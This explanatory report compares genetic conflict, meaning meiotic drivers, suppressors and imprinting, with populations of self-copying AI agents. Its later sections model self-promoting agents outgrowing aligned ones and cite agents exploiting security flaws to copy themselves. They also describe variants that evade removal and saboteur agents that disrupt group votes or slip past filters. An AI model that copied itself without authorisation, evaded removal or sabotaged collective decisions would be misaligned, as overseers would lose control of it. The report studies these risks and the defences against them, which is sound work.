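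In a post about the paper, Scott and West explain that they began with sex-ratio distorters and had planned a narrower paper about them. They then studied two quite different cases to see whether the result held, and developed the general model last. One case was a gene that causes its carrier to help relatives, but only if the carrier inherited it from its mother. The other was a gene on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to their neighbours. This gene makes a bacterium release a product that lowers its own fitness but benefits those neighbours, many of which carry the plasmid too. In all three cases, distorters were either weak or suppressed, provided that suppression reduced fitness only slightly. Three cases chosen for their differences are decent support for a general pattern, but all of them assume that one suppressor can completely block the distorter.

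### How long each side has to wait

The argument so far assumes that a suitable suppressor will soon appear. Scott and West's second model instead includes the waiting time. Suppose the genome has γ loci, and the cabal for a given distortion makes up a fraction θ of them. Each locus in the cabal produces a new distorter with probability ρD per generation. Once a distorter has appeared, each locus in the commonwealth produces a suppressor of it with probability ρS per generation.

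A new distorter then arises about every 1/(θγρD) generations, and its suppressor follows 1/((1 − θ)γρS) generations later. If both spread quickly once they appear, the trait is displaced by k during the wait for a suppressor and is at its optimum for the rest of the time. The fraction of time for which it is displaced is the second interval divided by the first. Multiplying this by k gives the average distortion:

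kθρD / ((1 − θ)ρS).

In one of the paper's examples, the genome has a million loci and both probabilities are one in 100 billion. If the cabal has 4% of the loci, a new distorter arises every 2.5 million generations and lasts about 104,000 generations before its suppressor appears. The trait is displaced 4.2% of the time, so if k is 0.6, the average distortion is 0.025. If the cabal instead has half the loci, both intervals are 200,000 generations. A new distorter then arises just as the old one's suppressor appears, so the average distortion is the full 0.6.

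Genome size, γ, does not appear in the formula. In a genome of two million loci, the cabal of 4% would produce a distorter every 1.25 million generations and the commonwealth would need only 52,000 generations to suppress it, so the trait would again be displaced 4.2% of the time. A higher mutation rate cancels out in the same way if it raises both probabilities equally. This refines Leigh's claim, because having many loci shortens the wait for the next distorter as well as the wait for a suppressor. The organism's protection therefore depends on the proportion of loci in the majority, not their number.

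The assumption of rapid spread is safe in this example. A distorter with a k of 0.6 becomes 12% more common each generation while it is rare, so it takes about 60 generations to go from one chromosome in 10,000 to one in ten, far fewer than the 104,000 generations before a suppressor appears. Scott and West also solved the equations without the assumption and found that the formula remained a good approximation.

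To estimate θ in real organisms, they divided the number of genes in a cabal by the number in the whole genome. The Y chromosome of *D. melanogaster*, which would gain from an excess of sons, has about 0.1% of the genes. In human females, genes on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, which would gain from an excess of daughters, make up about 4%. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, plasmids that could gain from extra production of shared goods carry an average of 3.6% of the genes.

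These shares are small, but some cabals are larger. Roughly a sixth of a fruit fly's genes are on its X chromosome, where many of the best-studied sex-ratio distorters are found. The table shows the average distortion for a k of 0.6, first with suppressors and distorters arising at equal rates, then with suppressors arising ten times more slowly.

| Cabal | Share of loci (θ) | Average distortion, equal rates | Average distortion, suppressors ten times slower |
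|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly Y chromosome | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| *E. coli* plasmids | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| Human X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Fruit fly X chromosome | about 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Largest possible cabal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For two entries in the last column, distorters arise faster than suppressors can stop them, so the formula no longer applies and the trait stays displaced by 0.6.

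The average loss can also be low even when the harm lasts a very long time. If c is k/2, a distorter with a k of 0.6 reduces fitness by 30% while it is unsuppressed. The loss averaged over the whole cycle is only 1.25%, because 104,000 generations with reduced fitness are followed by 2.4 million without the reduction. An X-linked driver could leave a real population without males in far fewer than 104,000 generations, but populations in the model cannot die out, so the average describes the traits of lineages that survive.

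### Where the majority does worse

The ratio of ρS to ρD matters as much as the size of the cabal, and nobody seems to have measured it. Scott and West used equal rates in their example for simplicity. For a cabal with 4% of the loci, the majority's advantage disappears if suppressors arise 24 times more slowly than distorters.

Such a difference is plausible, because ρS is an average over every locus in the commonwealth, including those that could never interfere with the distorter. If only one locus in a hundred could interfere, ρS would be a hundredth of the rate at those loci. Most loci in a cabal may likewise be unable to produce a distorter, which would lower ρD, and the two effects might cancel. They need not, however, since known suppressors such as *Nmy* arose through the copying and rearrangement of a driver's own sequence, which is much rarer than a change in a single DNA letter.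 SR, which the model covers, may be an example of a long wait for a suppressor, since Price and colleagues know of none that works against it.

Several distorters of the same trait may also be present at once. This is more likely in a large genome, because new distorters arise more often but selection takes about as long to remove each one. Genome size then matters, and whether a larger genome helps or harms the organism depends on how the distorters interact. Scott and West simulated two extremes of this interaction.

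Any active suppressor blocks an unrelated "low-sophistication" distorter at half strength, so two of them block it completely. Each surplus distorter of this type also reduces fitness by as much as the distortion itself. When several are present, they interfere with one another, and average distortion is lower in larger genomes. "High-sophistication" distorters each require their own suppressor and do less harm when they are surplus. With these, average distortion is higher in larger genomes, because the trait stays displaced until the last one is suppressed.

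These effects were substantial when the cabal contained half of the genome, but small when it contained a tenth. Scott and West argue that sophisticated distorters should arise less often because they are more complex. Their simulations assumed half the rate, but this figure was not estimated from data. They also found that distorters overlapped less when their strength could evolve, because they became stronger and selection removed them sooner. The average then moved back towards the value given by the formula.

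The available data agree with the direction of the predictions. Scott and West cite a survey of *D. simulans* in which populations with stronger sex-ratio drivers also had more suppression. They also cite laboratory populations of two *Drosophila* species that evolved suppressors. The data are not enough to test the formula for average distortion, because that would require knowing how often distorters and suppressors arise.

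### Whether an organism has a single purpose

Biologists who study behaviour usually treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and Scott and West wanted to explain why this assumption works as well as it does. It has helped biologists to predict foraging, parental care and sex ratios. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* credits Okasha with pointing out that such reasoning depends on a "unity of purpose" within the body. Selfish genes break that unity. The assumption's success is most puzzling for sex ratios, where it has made some of its most accurate predictions even though biologists have also found many distorters.

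Ågren and Clark write that most molecular biologists in the late 1980s regarded selfish genes as exceptions. That view became harder to hold as examples accumulated, especially after Austin Burt and Robert Trivers collected cases from across the living world in their book *Genes in Conflict* (2006). The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth praised the book but complained that it contained little theory. Scott and West accept that selfish genes may be common, but argue that they would still have little effect on traits if most were weak or suppressed.

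Gardner and Úbeda had already explained why finding a conflict does not reveal its outcome. They take each gene in turn and work out which trait value would leave the most copies of that gene if it had full control of the trait. Predicting the value that evolves requires a further model of how the genes share control. That value can be far from the organism's optimum even when the opposing interests are evenly balanced.

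Imprinted genes, whose activity depends on which parent they came from, show how this can happen. Suppose a gene produces a substance that helps a fetus take resources from its mother. When the fetus takes too much, a copy inherited from the mother loses more than one inherited from the father, because the mother's later offspring may also carry the maternal copy but may have a different father. Say the best total amount is 8 units for the maternal copy, 12 for the paternal copy and 10 for the fetus as a whole. Selection favours a less active maternal copy whenever the total is above 8, and a more active paternal copy whenever it is below 12. The maternal copy's output cannot drop below zero, so the paternal copy ends up producing all 12 units. Biologists call this the "loudest voice prevails" principle.

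A second imprinted gene that restrains growth may then evolve, with only the maternal copy active. Each gene's output can escalate to counteract the other's. Growth might return to the fetus's optimum, but the fetus would be producing large amounts of two substances that mostly cancel out. A mutation that disabled either gene would also do much more damage than before. Scott and West measure the distance between a trait and its optimum, so they would record almost no distortion here, even though the conflict would be harmful.

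They have a partial answer, because in their own model an imprinted gene ended up suppressed whenever its distortion did more harm than suppressing it. But mammals and seed plants still have a few hundred imprinted genes, so suppression has evidently not removed imprinting. Either the remaining distortions are too small for selection to act against, or suppressors have been slow to arise. Rautiala and Gardner (2023) note that researchers have linked conflicts within the genome to growth disorders, fertility problems and childhood cancers. Such diseases can occur even when a trait is near its optimum in most people.

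Conflict can also change the genome in ways that persist after the organism's traits have recovered. Presgraves and colleagues argue that repeated episodes of drive best explain many features of genomes that do nothing for the organism, including rearranged chromosomes and multiplied genes. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024) argue in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* that most solutions deal with the effects of a conflict and leave its source in place, because silencing one transposon leaves many others and it is practically impossible to make meiosis completely fair. This is consistent with Scott and West's second model, in which the majority never wins permanently and has to suppress one distorter after another.

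A more basic objection concerns what counts as the organism's interest. Scott and West define the individual as the majority interest within the genome, so θ can never exceed one half, and a victory for the majority is by definition a victory for the individual. This definition is harmless when a cabal has 4% of the genes and nearly all the others favour the same trait value, but it is less helpful if the genes divide into several groups, each with a different optimum.

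Joan Strassmann and David Queller allowed for such divisions in *The social organism* (2010), where they extended Leigh's parliament to include parties with different interests and committees that work on particular tasks. If only a few genes can influence a trait, a group that is a small minority of the genome could make up a large share of the committee for that trait, and θ would understate its power.

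Strassmann and Queller nevertheless regard organisms as real units. They define an organism by nearly complete cooperation among its parts and strong control of the remaining conflicts. In conference slides, Queller distinguishes potential conflict, which depends on how closely related and interdependent the parts are, from actual conflict. An organism can have a lot of potential conflict but little actual conflict, as Scott and West's models also predict.

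Other biologists set a stricter standard. *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* describes a principle, named after John Maynard Smith, that an entity can evolve adaptations only if selection within it is absent or negligible. Fair meiosis largely satisfies this requirement. But imprinted genes follow Mendel's first law and still conflict, so satisfying the principle does not guarantee unity among genes.

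Scott and West claim less than the title of their paper, *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, might suggest. They write that appreciable distortion will sometimes evolve and that a relative lack of it is only the most common outcome. They are also explaining how existing adaptations persist despite selfish genes, not how those adaptations first arose. And they point out that biologists assume fitness maximisation in order to work out which selective forces shaped a trait, not to claim that organisms are perfect. A small or occasional distortion does little harm for that purpose.

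According to *How many ways can you die?*, Okasha takes a similar position on organisms as agents. He accepts that unity of purpose sometimes breaks down, but does not think biologists must therefore stop treating organisms as agents. The dispute continues in *The Paradox of the Organism*, an essay collection edited by Ågren and Manus Patten. Publishers Weekly's review mentions one contributor who argues that "conflict" between the levels of an organism is only a metaphor.

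If the assumption of unity is an approximation, it should be more accurate for some traits than for others. Gardner and Úbeda suggest looking for conflict where genes are inherited most differently from the rest of the genome. Their main example is X-linked genes, which can differ from the majority over how much to help relatives, how much to invest in daughters and how showy a male should be. For a costly ornament that attracts mates but is useless to females, selection on ordinary genes favours the ornament if its cost is less than half of its benefit to males. The limit for X-linked genes is a third, because two-thirds of X chromosomes are in females, so a single optimum for the ornament would fit most of the genome but not the X.

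## Copying AI agents compared with reshuffled genes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can carry out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running code. Some agents can start copies of themselves, so self-promoting agents could multiply faster than aligned ones, much as a meiotic driver spreads. Leigh's argument relies on features of sexual reproduction. Unless groups of agents share those features, it gives no reason to expect an aligned majority to stop the self-promoting ones.

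### Does natural selection act on AI agents?

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to produce selfish AI agents even if nobody sets out to build them. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally perform better, and other companies will copy them. Hendrycks also argued that a population of altruists is unstable, because selfish agents that exploit the altruists leave more successors.

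Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, copies inherit their traits, and some systems leave more copies than others. But they compare it to the domestication of animals, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. AI developers also borrow improvements from one another and redesign systems from scratch, which makes lines of descent less distinct and weakens natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

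Three researchers who study evolution and AI think this danger is closer. In a paper summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

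Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that people bred dogs this way for thousands of years. He also pointed out that deceiving someone does not lead to more copies of a deployed model. That is a good reason to doubt that selection has already made today's models selfish, but it does not apply to agents that control their own copying. The two sides largely agree about those agents, and Boudry supports banning their release. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

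### Checking the conditions

Leigh's argument holds only if genes share one body and one route of reproduction, meiosis reshuffles them every generation, and the others lose when one cheats. New suppressors that do little harm themselves must also keep arising.

Genes can leave an organism's body only in its sperm, eggs or spores. An AI agent may be able to start copies of itself on other computers, so its lineage can grow even if its group fails at its task. AI agents are more like genes if only whole groups can multiply. For example, an operator might run many teams of 20 agents and relaunch the most successful teams, always with their original members. An agent that makes extra copies of itself during a task would then have no more copies in the next round, and it would be less likely to be relaunched if the extra copies made its team less successful.

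This works only if the operator controls every way of making copies. Müller and colleagues recommended that human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete", according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

Agents also lack the reshuffling that prevents most genes from sharing in a driver's gains. An agent that copies itself usually copies its weights (the numbers learned in training), instructions and working notes together, which in genetic terms means a recombination fraction of 0. Scott and West call a part of the genome a "coreplicon" if all of it is inherited in the same way and therefore favours the same trait values. An agent that copies itself whole is a single coreplicon. Every part of a self-promoting agent benefits from the extra copies, so the agent contains no unlinked majority that could gain by restraining it.

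Agents or their developers could mix traits by sharing code and instructions between lineages, much as plasmids carry genes between bacteria. This might spread a defence quickly, but it could spread a self-promoting instruction just as quickly.

Without reshuffling, cheats can also keep the same partners. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that two lineages that would each decline alone can grow when they interact. For example, suppose each lineage would halve every round by itself, but each agent enables the other lineage to make 0.6 extra copies. If both start with 100 agents, both have 110 after one round (50 + 60) and keep growing by 10% a round. Meiosis tends to break up such a partnership between genes unless they are tightly linked.

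Self-promoting agents reduce other agents' chances of multiplying if they all compete for limited computing power. But agents could also multiply without hindering one another while harming the people they work for, and selection among the agents would then not stop them. Scott and West's majority definition of an organism's interest would not apply to AI agents, because people set their task. Cadotte likewise treats controlling copying and protecting human interests as separate requirements, since agents that follow every rule about copying can still do harm.

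The supply of suppressors depends on how agents copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its weights exactly can multiply but cannot evolve, because the copies contain no new variation. Hintze also built small models that reproduce less exactly. Each one writes a program that trains the next model, and errors in the writing act as mutations. In one lineage, 43 of 60 offspring programs over three generations were exact copies, and all the mutations were lethal. When Hintze added text that the program does not use, a mutation in that text survived and passed to later generations. Reproducing by teaching a successor is still too difficult and expensive for a large model, so exact copying is more realistic for now.

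Defences have evolved without a designer in simpler digital populations. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a simulation by the ecologist Tom Ray in which programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of those parasites and forms of immunity. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs evolved and maintained strategies that did not destroy others, even when cooperation took several steps of computation. Selfishness is therefore not inevitable among evolving programs. However, these programs varied, so the results provide little evidence about exact copies of one AI model.

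AI agents might instead work out new defences by reasoning. But a thousand identical agents may have fewer chances of success than a thousand different loci, because they could all overlook the same weakness.

### A copying model

A calculation with numbers invented for this report illustrates how quickly self-promoting agents could take over. Suppose agents copy themselves in rounds, and each self-promoting agent leaves 25% more copies than an aligned one. The ratio of self-promoting to aligned agents then grows by 25% every round. If self-promoting agents start at 1% of the population, they make up 8.6% after 10 rounds, just over half after 21 and 98.7% after 40.

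Cadotte proved that selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a safety limit even though every agent's own rate stays the same. An evaluator who tested each kind of agent once, before the agents multiplied, could therefore approve a population that later becomes unsafe.

Now suppose that the group removes a fraction x of the self-promoting agents after each round of copying. If their copying advantage is a, the ratio changes by a factor of (1 + a)(1 − x) per round. It falls only if

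x > a/(1 + a),

which is 20% when a is 0.25.

| Copying advantage of self-promoting agents | Rounds to go from 1% to over half, without removal | Removal per round needed to stop the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | more than 4.8% |
| 25% | 21 | more than 20% |
| 100% | 7 | more than 50% |
| 300% | 4 | more than 75% |

Removal does more harm when the group makes mistakes. If the group catches 30% of self-promoting agents but also wrongly removes 2% of aligned ones, the threshold rises only slightly, from 20% to 21.6%. But when self-promoting agents are 1% of the population, the group removes between six and seven aligned agents for every self-promoting one.

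The number of self-promoting agents may still rise when the removal rate is above the threshold. Suppose that the group removes 30% of them per round and that the aligned population grows by 10% per round. Each self-promoting agent then leaves an average of 1.1 × 1.25 × 0.7 successors, or about 0.96, so each of their lineages eventually dies out. But if one in 1,000 new aligned copies becomes self-promoting through an error or tampering, self-promoting agents settle at about 0.8% of the population, and their number then grows by 10% per round like the rest of the population. Cadotte proved a general version of this result and concludes that developers must limit the production of new unauthorised agents as well as the survival of existing ones.

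Removal also favours agents that avoid it, which Cadotte compares to the survival of resistant bacteria after antibiotic treatment. If the group catches only 10% of a better-hidden variant each round, the ratio of that variant to aligned agents grows by 12.5% per round. The variant could go from one agent in 10,000 to more than half the population in 79 rounds, even while the group eliminates the original kind.

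### Who pays for removal

Removal takes computing time. Suppose that some aligned agents, the enforcers, do this work and therefore leave 2% fewer copies of themselves. Every aligned agent benefits equally from the removals, so enforcers become rarer relative to aligned agents that leave the work to others.

If all aligned agents were enforcers, the group would remove 30% of self-promoting agents per round, and this rate falls in proportion to the share of enforcers. When 90% are enforcers, the rate is 27%, which is enough to stop self-promoting agents from increasing. After 75 rounds, fewer than two-thirds of aligned agents are enforcers, so the rate falls below 20% and any self-promoting agents that remain or newly arise begin to increase.

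A genetic suppressor largely avoids this problem because, as Veller showed, the offspring that inherit it are less likely to inherit the driver. But copies of an enforcer are no safer from self-promoting agents than copies of an aligned agent that did nothing.

Enforcers could have a similar private benefit under some arrangements. For example, an enforcer might protect only the server where it and its copies run. Or the group could give enforcers the computing power that each removal frees. But this reward, like a genetic suppressor's advantage, shrinks as the cheats become rarer. If each removal frees enough computing power for one extra copy, self-promoting agents would have to make up about 6% of the population for the reward to cover the enforcers' 2% loss.

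Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would act, with human help, against any agent that tried to dominate the others. The idea resembles Leigh's parliament, except that the members would deliberately act together. Hendrycks warns that the coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against humans. Boudry also expects that people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down feral ones. In either case, enforcers would become rarer only if agents controlled their own copying, because people deciding which agents to copy could keep choosing enforcers despite the 2% loss.

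### Building the rule in from the start

Unlike natural selection, designers can put the same policing rule into every agent before copying begins, so the group does not have to wait for a suppressor to arise, and every aligned agent starts as an enforcer. Cadotte notes that multicellular organisms evolved controls over which of their cells reproduce, whereas AI developers can specify such controls in advance. Developers can decide who may copy a model, what its successors inherit and which resources a new copy can obtain.

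Whether the rule lasts depends on how faithfully agents copy it. Exact copying preserves it along with everything else. But if agents can revise their instructions, a copy that drops the rule avoids the 2% loss from enforcing it. In a population of 10,000 enforcers, the descendants of one such copy, if they survived the early rounds, would reduce enforcers to two-thirds of the population in about 420 rounds, or less than 18 days at one round per hour.

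Agents that train their successors could also lose the policing rule through drift. In Hintze's experiments, the inherited content that selection acted on adapted, while the rest drifted. A policing rule that did not help an agent get copied would therefore tend to decay.

Designers could also take copying out of the agents' control. If a separate system made all the copies and gave every agent the same number, self-promoting agents would have no advantage. Such a system would be the counterpart of fair meiosis, while a policing rule is closer to a suppressor. The copying system would work against any self-promoting agent that depended on it for copies, whatever the agent's methods, but not against one that found another way to copy itself. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI models exploited security flaws in computers to copy themselves onto them. An agent that could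 do this would regain its copying advantage, and the group would again have to find and remove its copies faster than it made them.

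## Groups of AI agents with a faulty or self-serving minority

Unlike genes, AI agents can hold a vote and treat the result as binding. If most agents in a group are aligned, they might outvote the self-promoting ones. The size of the majority they need depends on whether dishonest agents can tell different colleagues different things, and on how often the honest agents make the same mistake.

### Why more than half may not be enough

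Computer scientists worked out the basic thresholds long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an imaginary army whose generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some generals are traitors who may do anything to prevent agreement. The generals stand for the parts of a computer system, and engineers now use "Byzantine" for a part that can fail in any way, including by sending false information.

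Suppose each general tells the others his opinion and everyone follows the majority. If all the generals counted the same votes, a few traitors could change the result only when the loyal generals were almost evenly divided. But a traitor can send different messages to different generals. If two loyal generals favour attack and two favour retreat, a single traitor can make some of them count three to two for attack and others three to two for retreat, so that only part of the army attacks.

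To prevent this, the generals need a reliable way for one of them, the commander, to send an order to the others, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent.

With three generals, one of them a traitor, the loyal ones cannot be sure of acting on the same order. Suppose Lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant B claims to have heard "retreat". A cannot tell whether B is lying or the commander sent two different orders. A has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if B really did hear "retreat", B has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

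Larger groups have the same problem. If some method allowed six generals to cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, and that is impossible. In general, n members can tolerate f arbitrary faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of four can therefore tolerate one traitor and a group of ten can tolerate three, but a group of nine can tolerate only two. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not reduce the number of members needed.

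Lamport and colleagues also found a method that works at this limit. With four generals, the commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard. Each then follows the majority of his three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true versions each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision. Each additional traitor requires another round of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, one order takes 3,609 messages.

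The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. A lieutenant can then prove what the commander told him, and the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. Software can sign messages digitally, so a group of AI agents can avoid the two-thirds limit. The honest agents still need a majority to win a vote, because signatures only ensure that everyone counts the same votes.

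### When the majority makes the same mistake

These results assume that loyal members carry out the method correctly, but aligned AI agents can also make mistakes. Suppose that nine agents choose between two options and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of votes. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent. The table shows the effect of replacing some of the honest agents with saboteurs, which always vote for the wrong option.

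| Saboteurs among nine agents | Wrong majority if honest agents err independently | Wrong majority if honest agents make identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 10% |

Independent judgement gives the group a large margin of safety, but each saboteur removes much of it. With four saboteurs, all five honest agents must be right for the group to be right. In that case, honest agents that make identical errors do better than independent ones because they always vote the same way.

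Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

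Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A group of the best available models may therefore judge less independently than its variety of suppliers suggests. The same problem affects agents that check one another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

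Their main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often models fail on the same question, which matters more for a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting directly. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

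Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair, since the weaker models' votes counted equally. But if 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. Shared errors therefore probably explain much of the vote's poor performance.

Copies of one model can be even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents could create anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories. Even so, a trick that deceives one copy is likely to deceive many others, in which case a vote among them offers little protection.

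### Getting language models to agree

Agents often have to choose among many possible plans or values, which can take several rounds of discussion. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents built on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. The group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers, and no agent had any reason to prefer one over another.

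Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model did much better than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of 4 did better than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Telling groups that there might be saboteurs, when there were none, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse, even though a group of nine should be able to tolerate two. The groups rarely settled on a bad number and usually ran out of time.

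The stopping rule may have contributed, because a run ended early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. With four saboteurs among 12 agents, that could require the votes of all eight honest agents. Such a delay would help a self-promoting agent that faces removal, since it can keep copying itself until the others decide.

A simple fixed rule can restore agreement. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents built on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In theory, such a group can tolerate up to seven saboteurs. The saboteurs tried to split the group by proposing numbers near 0 or near 50. A filter discarded the f lowest and f highest proposals before the honest agents saw them, where f is the number of saboteurs. With four saboteurs, the filter removes 8 of the 19 proposals.

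In sets of ten trials with two or four saboteurs, groups without the filter agreed 0 to 80% of the time, depending partly on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the agents' answers. Groups with the filter agreed 90 to 100% of the time. The filter also worked in every trial when the researchers set f to 6 but included at most four saboteurs, so a group may need to know only an upper limit on the number of saboteurs.

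These saboteurs were easy to filter out, however, because they made extreme proposals and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a saboteur could get past it by staying within the range of the honest proposals. That would matter more in a real decision, where the saboteur might prefer some values in that range to others.

Both studies used models far weaker than the best now available, so their low success rates are poor evidence about current agents. The filter is of more lasting interest because it limits what a faulty or self-serving minority can do even if the honest agents don't recognise that minority.

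In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) proposed a method that applies the same principle to written answers. Several evaluator agents score every answer, and the group combines their scores using a kind of median. If three honest evaluators give a good answer 7, 8 and 8, and two saboteurs give it 0, the average is only 4.6, but the median is 7. The method resists saboteurs as long as most evaluators are honest.

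Some systems give more weight to agents that report high confidence, but a saboteur can easily report high confidence too. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that the agent receiving an answer judge how much confidence the answer deserves.

### How a small minority can change a convention

A determined minority can also prevail without a vote. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of agents that met in random pairs. In each encounter, each agent chose one of two names. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

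Groups that started without a convention soon settled on one name, and most models favoured one name over the other. To test how stable a convention was, the researchers started with a group in which every agent remembered only one name, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to overturn the less favoured name | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured name |
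|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

With Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the less favoured name even when there were no committed agents. A minority can therefore succeed much more easily if it promotes something the other agents already tend towards. Experiments with people have suggested that a committed minority must make up about 25% of a group to change its convention.

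With five committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets one in about 22% of its encounters. At first it would score far more by keeping the old name, so self-interest does not explain why the agents switched. But the agents in most of these groups remembered only five encounters, and about 7% of the time at least three of those five would, by chance, be with committed agents. An agent that follows its recent experience may then switch, which makes the new name more common and influences other agents.

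A longer memory might make a group harder to convert. The Llama 3 agents were converted by the smallest minority, but they remembered only three encounters, so the differences in the table may not be due to the models alone.

The experiment shows that a large majority can adopt a small minority's convention, but it doesn't test whether the majority can defend itself. Both names were equally good, so no agent had a reason to resist the change once enough others had switched. If the new convention harmed them, as a driver harms most of the genome, agents might resist it more strongly.

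### One bad member in a working team

In many teams, agents do different jobs and never vote. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent in each of six existing systems of two to five agents. Depending on the system, the teams wrote code, solved arithmetic problems, translated sentences or judged texts. In some trials, the researchers rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors. In others, they inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents did not know about the faulty one.

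Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to an agent at the top that compares several versions of the answer.

Extra honest agents helped little if none of them did the same work as the faulty one. In both linear systems the faulty agent wrote the code, so the others had no alternative version to choose. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so one faulty agent left it without an honest majority. The results support giving the same task to several agents and comparing their answers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of structure, because the researchers tested only two systems of each kind and the systems also differed in size.

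The team could recover much of the loss by checking its work. In the two most vulnerable systems, the researchers told every agent to challenge doubtful work and added an inspector to correct messages. This recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, saboteurs did more harm when the model was better. Rewriting one agent's instructions lowered performance by 11.4% when the agents used GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% when they used the more capable GPT-4o.

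An honest majority also helps only if agents notice which member is dishonest. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted what the other sources reported. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

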